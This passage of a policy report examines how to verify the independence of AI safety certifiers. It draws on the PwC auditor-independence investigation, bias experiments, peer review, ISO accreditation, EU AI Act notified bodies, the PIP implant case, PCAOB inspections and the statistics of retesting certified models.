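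| Report them | Staff think the form covers only current ties | The certifier declares "no material conflicts" and keeps its list private |
| Act on them | A manager tells an evaluator to sell some shares, and nobody checks | The evaluator transfers the shares to a relative |

Small error rates compound across the five steps. If a certifier handles 90% of its ties correctly at each step and the errors are unrelated, it will deal properly with only 59% of them (0.9⁵). If the certifier publishes its policy, outsiders can check how it defines a tie, but they can rarely see how thoroughly it searched for ties or why it dismissed one as minor.

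### What PwC's staff reported about themselves

The fullest record of people reporting their own ties comes from PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), an accounting firm formed by a merger in July 1998. Six months later the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, censured PwC after finding more than 70 instances in which partners, managers or the firm's pension fund bought securities of companies that the firm audited (SEC, 1999). PwC told its partners that the violations at the centre of the case, in an office in Tampa, Florida, were "aberrant".

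The SEC ordered PwC to investigate itself under an outside lawyer, Jess Fardella, and announced the findings on 6 January 2000 (CNNfn, *SEC hits Pricewaterhouse*, 2000). *Report of the Internal Investigation of Independence Issues at PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (Fardella, Hollander-Blumoff and colleagues, 2000) gives the full account.

The rules barred partners from owning any shares in a company PwC audited, even if they worked in consulting and had never dealt with that company. The ban extended to spouses, cohabitants and dependents. It also covered mutual funds that PwC audited, most loans from client banks, and credit card balances above $5,000 with a client. Staff below partner level had to avoid ties only to clients they served. Managers among them also had to avoid ties to clients for which their office did a significant part of the audit.

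Some of the distinctions were hard to remember. If a mutual fund that PwC didn't audit owned shares in a client, a partner could usually invest in the fund. If a unit investment trust, a similar product, owned the same shares, the partner could not.

In March 1999 PwC e-mailed a form to about 39,400 people and required them to report every violation since the last firm-wide declaration, in fiscal 1997. PwC warned them in bold capitals that the SEC might examine their answers and that a false statement could lead to criminal charges. PwC excluded former employees and others who should not have received the form, which left 36,170 people. Nearly half of the partners reported at least one violation.

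At PwC, all 12 regional partners who helped run the independence programme reported violations of their own, and one reported 38. Of the 43 partners on the firm's two senior management bodies, 31 also reported violations.

### What the random checks found

Fardella's team then tested the forms. PwC randomly selected 200 partners and 200 other professionals, who had to hand over tax returns, brokerage statements and loan records. PwC's lawyers removed the names, and PwC auditors compared the holdings with lists of prohibited companies. Fardella's team rechecked 30 of the files and found four violations the auditors had missed.

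| | Partners | Other professionals |
|---|---|---|
| **All staff who completed the form** | 2,698 | 33,472 |
| Reported at least one violation | 1,301 (48%) | 584 (2%) |
| Violations reported | 6,558 | 1,506 |
| **Random sample** | 200 | 200 |
| Had at least one unreported violation | 155 (77.5%) | 17 (8.5%) |
| Had any violation, reported or not | 173 (86.5%) | 21 (10.5%) |
| Violations they had reported | 470 | 13 |
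| Violations they had not reported | 1,105 | 28 |

The partners in the sample had reported only 30% of their violations, despite the threat of prosecution. Of the 173 partners with a violation, 18 had reported all of theirs.

A reader also could not have told from a partner's answers whether the form was complete. Of the 117 partners who reported no violations, 77% had at least one, and of the 83 who did report violations, 78% had left something out.

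The violation counts need careful reading because the investigators counted five holdings in the same family of mutual funds as five violations and did not record how much money was involved. PwC was also still waiting for some documents when the report came out. But the share of partners with an omission is more important than the number of violations, and it doesn't depend on how the investigators counted multiple holdings.

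The investigation also tested how well PwC judged its own violations. Regional partners decided which reported matters broke the rules, and they cleared 1,825 of 9,889. When Fardella's team rechecked a sample of the cleared matters, about 5% of the partners' cases were violations. The regional partners did much worse at deciding whether the merger alone had caused a violation, which would make it more excusable. In the files Fardella's team reviewed, they had attributed 363 violations to the merger, and about a quarter of these were misclassified. The team also noticed some errors in the other direction but did not measure how common they were.

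### Ignorance, poor systems or concealment?

PwC asked people to explain the violations they had reported. For 44% of violations, they said they had failed to check the lists of prohibited companies. They blamed a misunderstanding of the rules for 19% and not knowing what a spouse owned for 8%. PwC recorded no reason for 27%, and some people gave more than one. So ignorance accounts for roughly a quarter of the reported violations, and carelessness with the lists for a larger share.

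Poor systems made that carelessness more likely. An electronic search could fail if the user typed "Inc." and the list had "Corporation". Before the merger, staff at both firms could read the annual form as covering only what they owned on the day they signed, so someone who had broken the rules for months could sell the shares and sign honestly. Neither firm routinely checked that people had sold investments they were told to sell. In the offices the investigators studied, 1,022 of 12,496 forms from fiscal 1997 were missing, and one New York group had thrown away forms that reported nothing.

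The extent of concealment is much less certain. By December 1999 the investigators had interviewed 46 people with unreported violations, and only one admitted to knowingly leaving something out. Others said they had forgotten a holding, been too busy or misread the form. Fardella and colleagues thought that most omissions were unintentional. But they had not chosen the interviewees at random, most of whom had lawyers, and they did not assess in their report whether particular explanations were believable. A person who might face criminal charges has a good reason to claim forgetfulness, so more than one of the interviewees may have knowingly left something out.

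In at least one earlier case, a tax partner gave Coopers & Lybrand a false account of what he had done to fix a violation. He said he had given prohibited shares to his three adult children, but the Tampa investigation later found that he had given them to only one.

PwC's defenders could fairly say that the violations were mostly harmless. *Critical of Special Report* (2000), a letter to the editor of the Journal of Accountancy, called the vast majority "minor and inadvertent", words it attributed to the SEC's chairman, and argued that they would be permissible under rules the SEC had since proposed. Fardella's team did not assess whether any violation had affected an audit, and no such effect came to its attention. Only two of the 200 sampled partners had unreported violations connected with audit work. These findings offer some reassurance about PwC's audits but less about self-reporting,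 because partners who failed to report trivial holdings that they could have sold can't be relied on to report more damaging ties.

The 77.5% figure probably overstates the problem for AI certifiers. PwC's partners had to avoid thousands of companies and funds, while an AI evaluator might need to remember five or six developers. But shareholdings are recorded, so a checker can find them, whereas there is usually no record of a friendship with a developer's head of safety or the hope of a job there.

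### Bias that people don't notice

Better lists would have solved much of PwC's problem, but a self-audit also requires someone to judge whether a tie is serious, and that person usually works for the certifier. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict has compromised them.

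Three of the four researchers later published experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010). They first gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five difficult accounting problems. They told half of the auditors that the company they were judging had hired them and the other half that an outside investor had. The auditors then decided whether the company's accounts followed the rules.

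Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The difference is modest, about two extra approvals for every five auditors, but the client was imaginary and the auditors had nothing to gain. They were also on their guard. All had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". The auditors' own valuations also tended to favour the company, but the difference was not statistically significant.

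This experiment could not show whether the auditors knew they were favouring the client. Two more experiments, with 112 people each, examined this question. Participants negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients, then gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. An agent earned an extra $3 if the estimate was within $3 million of the experts' figure of $14 million.

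| | Experiment on pay | Experiment on relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Average private estimate by buyers' agents | $9.8 million | $11.3 million |
| Average private estimate by sellers' agents | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |
| Gap between them | $7.8 million | $5.2 million |
| Gap that the agents thought their roles had caused | $1.0 million | $1.8 million |

The agents knew that their roles had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. They were also overconfident. In the experiment on relationships, 57% bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were.

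How the researchers paid the agents made no significant difference to the private estimates. Agents on a fixed fee showed the bias too, as did agents who never met their clients. The results show that a bias can arise without a financial motive. But each experiment had only 56 agents, divided among six groups, and the sums were tiny, so the results don't show that money has no effect, and they are compatible with the evidence that fees influence credit ratings.

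Moore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in the experiments faced punishment for a biased answer, whereas a real auditor might. Some agents may also have stuck to their public advice to look consistent. And the agents began as advocates, which a certifier should never be. The comparison fits a self-auditor better. A chief executive who has spent a year telling donors and governments that the organisation is independent has been an advocate for that claim, and may sincerely give a biased answer when asked to judge it impartially.

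Penalties can do little about a sincere but biased judgment, because the person making it doesn't know it is biased. They are more useful against someone who is tempted to leave out a fact they know.

### What only the certifier knows

Self-reporting still uncovered far more at PwC than the regulator had. The SEC's case rested on just over 70 instances, many connected with one office, while PwC's staff reported 8,064 violations within a few months. Outsiders would have had trouble finding most of these because brokerage accounts are private. Conflicts among AI evaluators are also hard for outsiders to find. Without METR's disclosures, readers would probably not have known that one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic.

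A written declaration also creates a record that a regulator can later compare with the facts. Someone who signed "none" in response to a question about job offers can't later claim that an offer didn't seem relevant, as someone who never answered the question could.

The threat of punishment seems to have led more PwC partners to report violations. In August 1998 the firm asked partners whether they had sold the investments that the merger had made improper, and 281 reported a violation. In March 1999, when the SEC was watching and partners had been warned about criminal charges, 842 reported violations that PwC attributed to the merger. Some of those attributions were wrong, but even three-quarters of 842 would be more than twice the August total. Publicity about the Tampa case probably contributed to the increase too.

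Self-reporting also takes little work. PwC covered 36,170 people mainly by e-mail, whereas checking 400 of them took lawyers and auditors months. And it can lead people to fix problems without further prompting. After a letter from PwC's leaders, one partner reviewed his investments again and found five past violations that he had missed.

These are good reasons to require a self-audit as a source of facts, but they don't support letting the certifier decide what those facts mean.

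### When accounting firms reviewed one another

Accountants have tried peer review, in which firms review one another, as a middle course between self-audit and outside inspection. Löhlein (2016), in *From peer review to PCAOB inspections*, traces this to 1977, when the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) set up a voluntary programme after scandals had led some in Congress to call for government inspection. Too few firms joined. The institute's members voted down compulsory review once before accepting it in January 1988. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress replaced peer review with government-backed inspection for auditors of listed companies.

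Firms that audited listed companies had to undergo a review every three years. They could choose another firm to review them, but two firms could not review each other. Reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of files, then published a clean opinion or described the weaknesses they found. Critics called the system "clubby" and argued that a firm could hide its faults by improving its paperwork and coaching its staff.

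Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, tested whether the opinions gave clients useful information. They examined 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003. In 914 of these, a single firm had reviewed another. The reviewed firm's number of clients rose by an average of 3.5% in the year after a clean opinion and fell by an average of 6.8% in the year after an opinion that described serious weaknesses.

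The reviews apparently gave clients new information, even though most firms had chosen their own reviewers. Hilary and Lennox found no sign that clients were already leaving firms with bad reputations in the year before the opinions came out. Clients also responded only to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves.

This is the best evidence in favour of peer review, but three-quarters of the firms had no net change in clients. The study also could not count the faults that reviewers missed, and clients may have been reacting to incompetence more than to any lack of independence. The reviews did cover independence, and both of PwC's predecessors had to undergo them, yet the extent of the violations at PwC emerged only after the SEC intervened.

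Overall, the 47 studies that Löhlein reviewed linked both peer review and government inspection with better audits. But many of the studies contradicted one another, and investors, bankers and audit committees did not seem to find the review and inspection reports very useful. In a survey that Hilary and Lennox cite, 28% of audit committees had looked at peer review opinions before choosing an auditor.

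AI evaluators could review one another's independence in the same way, and they would know where to look for conflicts, but there are so few of them. If only three certifiers can test frontier models, a ban on mutual reviews leaves a circle in which A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A. Each would know that the others could retaliate, if only indirectly. They may also share donors, and a reviewer is unlikely to object to a tie it has itself.

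### Managing conflicts or removing them

Many critics of self-audits think a certifier has to eliminate its conflicts of interest because it can't manage them, so self-audits start from the wrong premise. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from an Irish civil liberties group to the European Commission, applies this view to the expert panel that helps enforce the EU's AI Act. The act requires panel members to be independent of AI providers but also refers to "actively" managing their conflicts. In response, ICCL quoted David Michaels, a former head of US workplace safety: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

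The researchers who ran the bias experiments similarly concluded that if auditors can't correct for a bias they don't notice, the only remedy may be to remove the relationship that causes it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* traces many of the difficulties to the client-pays model. The accounting profession maintains that auditors can still be independent enough for others to rely on them.

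Another researcher, Nelson, argued for trusting the auditing profession and collecting more data before reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform and that the industry had used such arguments to protect its income. The experiments support their concern about bias, but a legislator can't infer from an 8-point difference on hypothetical problems how much a particular reform would achieve.

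Removing a tie is clearly better where the tie is unnecessary, as with shares in a developer. But some ties come with the expertise a review needs. When accountants reviewed the independence controls of four large firms in 2002, the outside consultants included seven retired partners of those firms, according to AICPA's *Report on the Independence Quality Control Systems of the Four Reviewed Firms* (2002). The organisers kept each of them off the team responsible for reviewing his old firm, although some advised on particular parts of that review. The four firms paid for the work, and an overseer with no financial ties to them monitored it.

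ICCL expected the Commission to find impartial experts easily, since public money supports many leading academics. That may be true for a panel of advisers, but it is less likely for teams that must test unreleased frontier models, because those teams can hardly do without former industry staff.

PwC's experience also weakens the distinction between managing conflicts of interest and removing them. Its rules required removal, but 86.5% of the sampled partners had broken those rules. A ban works only if someone finds the forbidden ties, and that search usually starts with self-reporting. Certifiers therefore need a reliable self-audit even where the rules ban a conflict.

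### Conditions for a useful self-audit

A certifier can be trusted to collect much of the evidence about its own independence, as long as someone else decides what to collect, checks the evidence and judges the result.

A regulator or standards body should write the questions for the self-audit so that the certifier can't leave out awkward subjects. The questions should cover a stated period, including ties that have ended. The old forms at PwC's predecessors didn't, so people could sell their shares shortly before signing and not report them.

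The certifier should attach the underlying facts, such as every large donor and the amount given, every director's employers, and its income from each developer. PwC took this approach after the investigation. It required partners and managers to enter all their investments in a database, whether or not they thought them improper, and a computer checked the entries against the list of prohibited companies, so the person with the conflict no longer made the first judgment. Private details, such as an employee's brokerage statements, can go to the regulator without being published.

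One named senior person should sign the self-audit and state which records they examined. Fardella's team found that some people at PwC had declared themselves independent without any reasonable basis. An unfounded declaration will be harder to make for a signatory who has to write "I checked the donor register and asked all 30 staff".

False or careless statements should have consequences, but ties that a certifier reports voluntarily should usually be treated more gently, or people will have a reason to hide them. The SEC (2000) took this approach after the PwC case. It invited other large accounting firms to review their staff's holdings under the supervision of independent lawyers, and participating firms were safe from enforcement for all but the most serious violations.

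**Outside sampling.** Someone from outside should check a random selection of the answers against records. If f is the share of people who left something out and n is the number of people checked, the chance of catching at least one omission is roughly:

> 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At PwC, 77.5% of partners had left something off their forms, so checking two of them would have had a 95% chance of revealing that the forms were unreliable. If only one person in ten had left something out, it would take 22 checks to have a 90% chance of finding an omission, so a certifier with 30 staff might as well have everyone checked. For ties that leave no financial record, the checker could ask developers to list their payments and job offers to the certifier's staff, then compare those lists with the staff's forms.

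Both versions of California's SB 813 fall well short of these conditions.

| Condition | Self-audit clause, 2025 | Annual report, 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Four topics, but no set questions | Relevant changes in governance policies and funding |
| Raw data | Findings only | Not required in the report, though the agency can demand documents to verify an application |
| Named signatory | None specified | None specified |
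| Penalties | The Attorney General could revoke a designation if a material change compromised independence | The agency can suspend or end a designation, including for misrepresentation in an application |
| Outside sampling | None | None |

The 2025 clause called for conclusions instead of data. A certifier could have reported that its funding was "diverse" without disclosing that two-thirds of it came from people who owned shares in developers. If its managers believed this description, the threat of losing the designation would not have made them change it.

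The 2026 report covers only changes, so its value depends on what the agency collects from applicants. The agency could ask each applicant for a signed list of donors, directors and clients, with amounts, and for the full list again every year. It could also treat a false annual report as seriously as a false application. It would have to find the staff and money itself to check a sample of the answers.

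## Accreditation, inspection and repeat testing by outsiders

California's Government Operations Agency could use outsiders, rather than only its own staff, to check certifiers. It could require accreditation, send inspectors to read the files of finished assessments, or pay another evaluator to repeat a sample of the tests. An accreditor mostly finds faults in how a certifier is organised, such as an assessor who also sells advice to clients. An inspector can find a conclusion that the evidence in the file doesn't support. Only someone who retests the AI system is likely to notice that the evidence itself is wrong.

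### What an accreditor examines

Accreditors and certifiers work to a family of standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body, the IEC.

| Standard | Who must meet it | Main rules on impartiality |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors | Sell no certification or consultancy; the people who decide on accreditation must not have carried out the assessment |
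| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, services and processes | Do not design, make or supply the certified product, or advise clients on it; resist commercial and financial pressure |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Sell no advice on management systems; wait at least two years before certifying a system after auditing it internally for the client |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems | Follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, with added requirements such as knowledge of AI |

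ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures by which companies manage their AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the bodies that certify companies against that standard. A certificate means that the company has a working process for identifying and handling the risks of its AI, not that any particular model passed a safety test. A customer who sees "ISO certified" on a website could easily think that a model had passed one.

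The choice of standard also affects what an accredited certifier has to know. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that Europe's accreditors prefer ISO/IEC 17065 for certifiers that use the EU AI Act's own assessment procedure, because that procedure includes a review of technical documents as well as the management system. For some machinery, boats and radio equipment, the accreditors prefer ISO/IEC 17021-1 but also require the auditor to know the product.

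ISO/IEC 17021-1 describes payment by the client as a potential threat to impartiality, but neither it nor ISO/IEC 17065 bans such payment. Both standards require the certifier to identify its own conflicts of interest, deal with them and keep records. The accreditor then examines how the certifier has done this.

An accreditor reads the certifier's policies, contracts, ownership records and some client files, and interviews staff. If a file shows that the person who approved a certificate had also tested the product, the certifier has broken ISO/IEC 17065. The accreditor also watches some of the certifier's assessors at work. Under ISO/IEC 17011, it must return at least every two years and, within five years, cover everything the certifier is accredited to do.

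Accreditation improves on a self-audit because an outsider chooses which files to open. But the accreditor starts from the certifier's own list of conflicts, and both kinds of review will probably miss a tie that appears in neither the list nor the files, such as a friendship or a hoped-for job.

Accreditors do refuse certifiers. *Presentation Forum Certification 2025* (2025), from France's national accreditor, Cofrac, reports 531 decisions on certifiers: 210 favourable, 248 favourable with conditions, 42 unfavourable with conditions and 31 unfavourable. About 14% went against the certifier, which is good evidence that Cofrac doesn't approve applications automatically. The figures don't separate impartiality problems from missing paperwork or weak technical skills, and they can't show how many favourable decisions were mistakes.

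### Who pays the accreditor

Certifiers usually pay their accreditor, just as clients pay their certifier, but this puts less pressure on the accreditor to be lenient, at least in the EU. Each member state has a single national accreditation body, which Jacobs and colleagues describe as a non-profit public authority, so a certifier that dislikes its findings generally can't take its business to a rival. The business that leniency would protect, V in the inequality V > pL, is therefore close to zero, where pL is the expected loss from discovery. An accreditor with several hundred certifiers would also lose little if one left.

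Several private accreditors compete in the United States, and certifiers can choose among them, so the worry about a "race to the bottom" applies to accreditors too. The main safeguard is peer evaluation, in which accreditors from different countries examine one another. It has the same weakness that critics saw in peer review among accounting firms. An examiner may be lenient because a friend of the accreditor it examines could examine it next time.

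*Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a Schwartz Reisman Institute report by a working group of academics, companies and assurance firms, warns that very few experts understand both AI and certification. An accreditor without such experts can confirm that an evaluator followed its written method for testing whether a model would help build a weapon, but it cannot judge how good that method is.

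### The EU's notified bodies

The EU's AI Act goes beyond voluntary accreditation. A certifier must obtain authorisation from a member state before it can assess "high-risk" AI systems under the act, and it then becomes a notified body. The independence rules are in Article 31, and the official text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31* is broader than California's SB 813 in one important respect. A notified body must be independent of:

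- the provider, meaning the company responsible for the AI system it assesses
- any other operator with an economic interest in that system
- any competitor of the provider

The rule on competitors fills a gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. A significant Anthropic stake in a company like Goodfire would probably disqualify that company from assessing a high-risk system made by OpenAI.

Under Article 31, a notified body, its top managers and its assessors must not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. The body may still use an assessed system that its own operations require. None of them may do anything that might conflict with their independent judgment, particularly consultancy. The body must write down and apply procedures to protect impartiality, employ enough experts of its own to judge any work it contracts out, and carry liability insurance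 unless the state takes on the liability.

Article 31 doesn't limit the share of a notified body's income that may come from one provider, and it doesn't mention donors or the composition of the board. A provider may choose any notified body that covers its type of system. The EU has therefore kept the client-pays model and added rules on ownership, consultancy and staff.

Authorities under the EU AI Act have stronger powers than California's agency. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended act, a notified body must hand over its files on request, including the provider's documents. If the national authority finds that the body no longer meets Article 31, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's authorisation. It must then assess the effect on certificates already issued and make the body suspend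 or withdraw any it should not have issued. The European Commission can also investigate, and can withdraw the authorisation itself if the member state fails to act. This matters because a country may be reluctant to close a certifier that employs hundreds of its citizens.

### Which AI systems need a notified body

Far fewer AI systems need a notified body than the length of these rules suggests.

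| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the official standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions | As above, except that a public authority takes the place of the notified body | 2 December 2027 |
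| Systems for hiring, education, credit and other listed uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A company that sells software for rejecting job applicants can assess its own product. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to such uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

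The rules also don't require a notified body to assess general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission supervises those models through its AI Office. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office will also supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and will be responsible for their conformity assessments, with some exceptions. For the largest developers, a public body may do much of the work that a private certifier would do elsewhere.

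Jacobs and colleagues criticise how the act treats AI inside products. The act counts such AI as high-risk only if the law covering the product already requires an outside assessment. Adding AI to a safety component doesn't trigger that requirement, even though the AI may make the product more dangerous. Their example is custom-made diagnostic software, which can avoid outside assessment because it isn't implanted, although its mistakes could kill a patient. The four researchers work for Germany's accreditor, which would gain work if more products needed accredited assessors, but anyone can check their reading against the text of the law.

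The dates in the table come from an amendment that postponed the original act's requirements, which would have applied to most high-risk systems from August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the amendment to 27 July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national assessment systems. Orrick notes that systems in the December 2027 group that are already on the market by then will generally escape the requirements unless someone substantially modifies them later.

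For 18 months, the amendment also lets existing notified bodies for products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products, if earlier checks covered the bodies' independence and competence. They must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. That is about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect, so the temporary permission will mainly help manufacturers who want certificates early. The delay gives authorities more time to examine certifiers, but it also means nobody yet has a useful record of how Article 31 works in practice.

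### The PIP breast implants

Certification of medical devices in Europe has a much longer record, which includes a large fraud that a notified body missed. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP had told TÜV that it used an approved silicone gel, but it was filling at least some of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone.

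TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) gives the company's side. Its auditors examined PIP's design file, production records and manufacturing instructions, all of which named the approved gel. They did not test finished implants, because the regulations gave TÜV the job of verifying the manufacturer's procedures. PIP hid its use of a different gel from them. The fraud came to light in 2010, when the French medicines regulator inspected PIP, and TÜV then suspended the certificates.

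The courts have disagreed about TÜV's responsibility for more than a decade. A French court found it liable in 2013 and ordered it to pay millions of euros. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports that an appeal court reversed the ruling in July 2015, leaving hundreds of women having to repay their damages. In October 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, ordered a retrial. TÜV maintained that the fraud had been "undetectable", according to Medical Xpress (2018).

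In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies have no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But *Dispositif médical non conforme* (Wery, 2017) explains that a notified body that has signs of a faulty device must take all the steps necessary to do its job. TÜV emphasises the first part of the ruling, while its opponents emphasise the second.

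The dispute was then over whether there had been signs. In February 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found an "obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the court ordered TÜV to compensate more than 13,000 women. The Paris appeal court also held TÜV partly responsible but rejected many of the claims. TÜV's lawyer complained in Le Quotidien du Médecin that this ruling contradicted a decision from Versailles.

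An inspector can easily check for unapproved material by comparing a factory's purchases with its production. This takes no laboratory, but the inspector has to ask for the accounts. Suppose, with invented figures, that an implant takes 300 grams of gel and a factory makes 10,000 implants a year, so it needs three tonnes of gel. If its accounts show only one tonne from the approved supplier, the other two tonnes came from somewhere else.

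On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation overturned all or part of the judgments from three appeal courts and sent the dispute to Lyon. Its *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) states that where there are signs of a faulty device, the notified body must check the devices, check the raw material records or visit without warning. The French medical journal Prescrire interprets the ruling as finding that TÜV had missed several such signs. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) lists two further 2024 decisions on whether the circumstances could have enabled a certifier to detect the defect.

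PIP paid for its certification, as manufacturers did throughout the industry. But the rulings concern what TÜV should have checked and do not establish that TÜV was lenient with PIP to keep its fees. The criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud. An independent certifier with the same narrow task and the same trust in its client's paperwork could also have missed the silicone, so independence would have helped little unless the certifier used it to inspect what PIP wanted to hide.

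The EU's 2017 law on medical devices requires a notified body to visit the manufacturer without warning at least once every five years and test a sample of devices. As a general rule, the same lead auditor may not audit one manufacturer for more than three years in a row. The AI Act adopts part of this approach, since a notified body that isn't satisfied with a provider's tests must run its own.

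An AI certifier could make the PIP mistake by testing a model that differs from the one customers use. The developer might have added a safety filter for the test or removed one afterwards to make the product faster. The developer's deployment log, which records the exact version running on its servers, is the equivalent of the gel accounts. A certifier can compare that version's digital fingerprint with that of the model it tested, and should be able to do so without warning the developer.

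### Inspectors for auditors

The best-known body that inspects private assessors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its five members and approves its budget. Only two of the five may be, or have been, certified public accountants. Most of its money comes from compulsory fees that listed companies and brokers pay in proportion to their size, so an audit firm can't punish the inspectors by withholding payment.

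Every year the PCAOB inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors read the working papers, question the auditors and publish the serious faults. They choose some audits at random but most because they look likely to contain mistakes, so a high failure rate in a report is not the firm's overall failure rate. The PCAOB keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, but their clients may never learn of a weakness that lasted for years.

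In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), which Stein and colleagues cite on the importance of access, Phillip Lamoreaux tested whether auditors behave differently when they could be inspected. Many foreign companies sell shares in the United States but use auditors in their home countries. Some governments let the PCAOB inspect those auditors, while others, including China's, refused for years. Lamoreaux could therefore compare auditors who had to follow the same American rules but faced different risks of inspection.

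Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than auditors in countries closed to inspectors. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. These differences were absent before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the countries open to inspectors already had better auditors. The measures are indirect, since a warning can be unnecessary, and they concern the quality of audits more than the auditors' independence. But the differences all suggest that auditors open to inspection were more willing to report bad news, which is hardest for auditors who depend on their clients.

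China let the PCAOB inspect audit firms there in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove companies from American stock exchanges if inspectors could not examine their auditors. In its first inspections of two large firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, the PCAOB found serious faults in seven of the eight audits it reviewed. The sample was small and chosen partly for risk, but the result fits Lamoreaux's. A legislature could similarly refuse to recognise an AI safety certificate unless inspectors can see the certifier's files.

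Since the 2022 round, inspection reports on individual firms have also included a separate section on independence. It covers possible violations that inspectors found and, for the largest firms, violations that the firm found itself. Personal investments in audit clients still appear in this section more than twenty years after the PricewaterhouseCoopers case, as do problems such as services that the client's audit committee had not approved in advance. The PCAOB warns readers not to rank firms by the number of violations they found themselves, because a high number may mean that a firm has many clients or searches thoroughly. A regulator of AI certifiers would need to treat such counts with the same caution, because certifiers would otherwise learn to search less.

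Inspectors can also have conflicts of interest. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from former PCAOB employees who had moved to KPMG and from a current PCAOB employee who wanted to work there. KPMG staff improved some of the files before the inspections. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in internal exams. AI inspectors will be able to multiply their salaries by moving to a developer or a certifier, so a waiting period for departing inspectors is at least as important as one for evaluators. The list of cases to be inspected should also stay secret until just before the inspections.

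Inspection also depends on political support. In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate did not agree.

### What a repeat test can catch

An inspector who reads a file may find that everything in it is in order, as TÜV's auditors did at PIP. Repeat testing avoids this by producing new evidence. Suppose a certifier has issued 60 certificates, of which 6 are wrong, and a regulator picks 10 at random and has someone else repeat the tests. The chance that the first pick is a sound certificate is 54 in 60. If it is, the chance for the second is 53 in 59, and so on for ten picks:

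> chance of missing all six = 54/60 × 53/59 × 52/58 × … × 45/51 ≈ 32%

The chance of catching at least one is therefore about 68%. (The shortcut used earlier for staff declarations, 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, gives 65%. It ignores the fact that nobody tests the same certificate twice, which matters when the sample is a sizeable part of the whole.)

| Certificates retested, out of 60 | Chance of catching at least one if 6 are wrong | If 3 are wrong | If 1 is wrong |
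|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 23% | 8% |
| 10 | 68% | 43% | 17% |
| 20 | 92% | 71% | 33% |
| 30 | 99% | 88% | 50% |

Retesting a sample of certified models is a good way to expose a careless certifier, but it can easily miss a single bad certificate. If one of 60 certificates covers a model that could cause a catastrophe, a random sample of 10 will miss it five times out of six. A regulator should therefore retest all of the few most dangerous models and sample the rest.

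Retesting can still discourage a deliberate false pass. A certifier considering approving one failing model faces a 10 in 60 chance, or 17%, that the regulator will retest it. In the earlier example of a client worth $2 million, a false pass became unprofitable once the chance of discovery passed 10%, so this rate of retesting would be enough if the retest always found the fault.

A retest won't always recognise a wrong certificate. If it does so only 70% of the time, the chance that the sample of 10 exposes at least one of the 6 wrong certificates falls from 68% to 54%. For a single false pass, the chance of discovery falls from 17% to 12%, which is only just high enough to make cheating unprofitable. The quality of the retests matters about as much as their number, and a regulator that buys twenty cheap retests may get less for its money than one that buys ten good ones.

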